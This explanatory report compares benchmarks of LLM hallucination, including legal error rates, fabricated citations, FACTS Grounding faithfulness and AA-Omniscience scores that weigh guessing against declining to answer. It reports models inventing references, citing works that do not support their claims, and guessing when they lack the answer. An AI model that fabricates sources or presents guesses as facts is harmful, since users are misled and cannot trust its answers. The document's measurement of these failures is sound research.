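Reasoning reduced GPT-5.2's errors, but more reasoning didn't always reduce them further. Without search, its error rate on legal questions was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the highest. With more reasoning, its answers also cited more sources and made more claims, which created more chances for error.

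In a separate test of 350 short questions, models often declined to answer questions about invented paintings or papers but tended to guess about real, obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has usually seen some trace of the obscure item, which makes it more likely to guess. If so, a system that searches only when the model is uncertain would miss many of the questions where search would help most.

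Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 date from late 2025 and have since had several successors, so these rates describe the best systems at the start of 2026.

### Have fabricated references disappeared?

The newest models have nearly stopped inventing citations. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One finding came from a 2023 study in which ChatGPT wrote short literature reviews and 55% of its citations were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, though some other models still did. Queen and Zou class the finding as expired, meaning that the fitted trend had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less by September 2026.

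But they also found that hallucinations in specialist subjects and invented software packages had lessened without disappearing. The citation test checks only whether a cited work exists. On HalluHard, models cited real works that didn't support the claim much more often than they cited fake ones, and fewer fake references don't necessarily mean fewer unsupportive ones.

Errors from older models also remain in the literature. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four research archives and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025 alone. This doesn't contradict Queen and Zou's result, because researchers wrote those papers with earlier models, and not always with the best ones available. Yin found that preprint moderation and journal publication caught only a fraction of the errors. A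 search system that retrieves one of these papers can accurately copy a false reference from it.

### Faithfulness to a supplied document

FACTS Grounding, a test from Google DeepMind, gives the model a document instead of having it search for one. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues designed it to measure whether long answers stay accurate to that document while following the user's request (*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, 2025). According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the first version had 1,719 examples, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Three language models from different companies first decided whether an answer was eligible and then whether the document supported it. The eligibility check makes it harder to score well by writing one safe sentence.

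Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first version with 83.6%. The second version, which *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) introduced, kept the same prompts but changed the judges. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists scores for three models from 2025, along with their scores on a separate set of factual questions that they had to answer from memory:

| Model | Supplied documents | Questions from memory |
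|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |

Different judges scored the two versions, so the drop from 83.6% to about 69% doesn't mean that newer models are less faithful. The rankings are more informative. Gemini 3 Pro was more than 20 points ahead of GPT-5 on the memory questions but level with it on supplied documents, so a model that knows more facts isn't necessarily better at keeping to a text.

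### What models do without a source

When retrieval fails, the result depends on which facts the model has learned and whether it declines to answer when it lacks them. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures both with 6,000 questions. Its index runs from −100 to 100. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and declining leaves the score unchanged, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely right than wrong. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

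By late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Changes to the questions in the meantime don't explain the rise, because models scored an average of two points lower on the revised test than on the old one (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The revised test has 3,000 questions and allows no tools.

The published hallucination rate is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. The scores can be converted into shares of all questions, with rounding:

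| Model | Index | Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | Declined or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 46 | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% |

Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers. Per 100 questions, it gave about 7 more correct answers than Carbon and about 13 more wrong ones. Carbon's hallucination rate was nearly three times that of its predecessor, Argon, but Carbon gave only about 3 more wrong answers per 100 questions and 10 more correct ones.

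When a search finds nothing, a model that behaves like Argon will usually respond that it has no answer, and the system can then search again or tell the user. A model that behaves like Opus 5.5 will correctly answer more of these questions from memory, but when it lacks the answer, it will guess about half the time.

Kalai and colleagues complained that hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards, but this one now does. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives accuracy on these questions 10% of the weight in its overall ranking of models, and avoiding hallucination 5%. A developer who wants a high rank therefore has some reason to train a model to say "I don't know", but more reason to train it to answer correctly.
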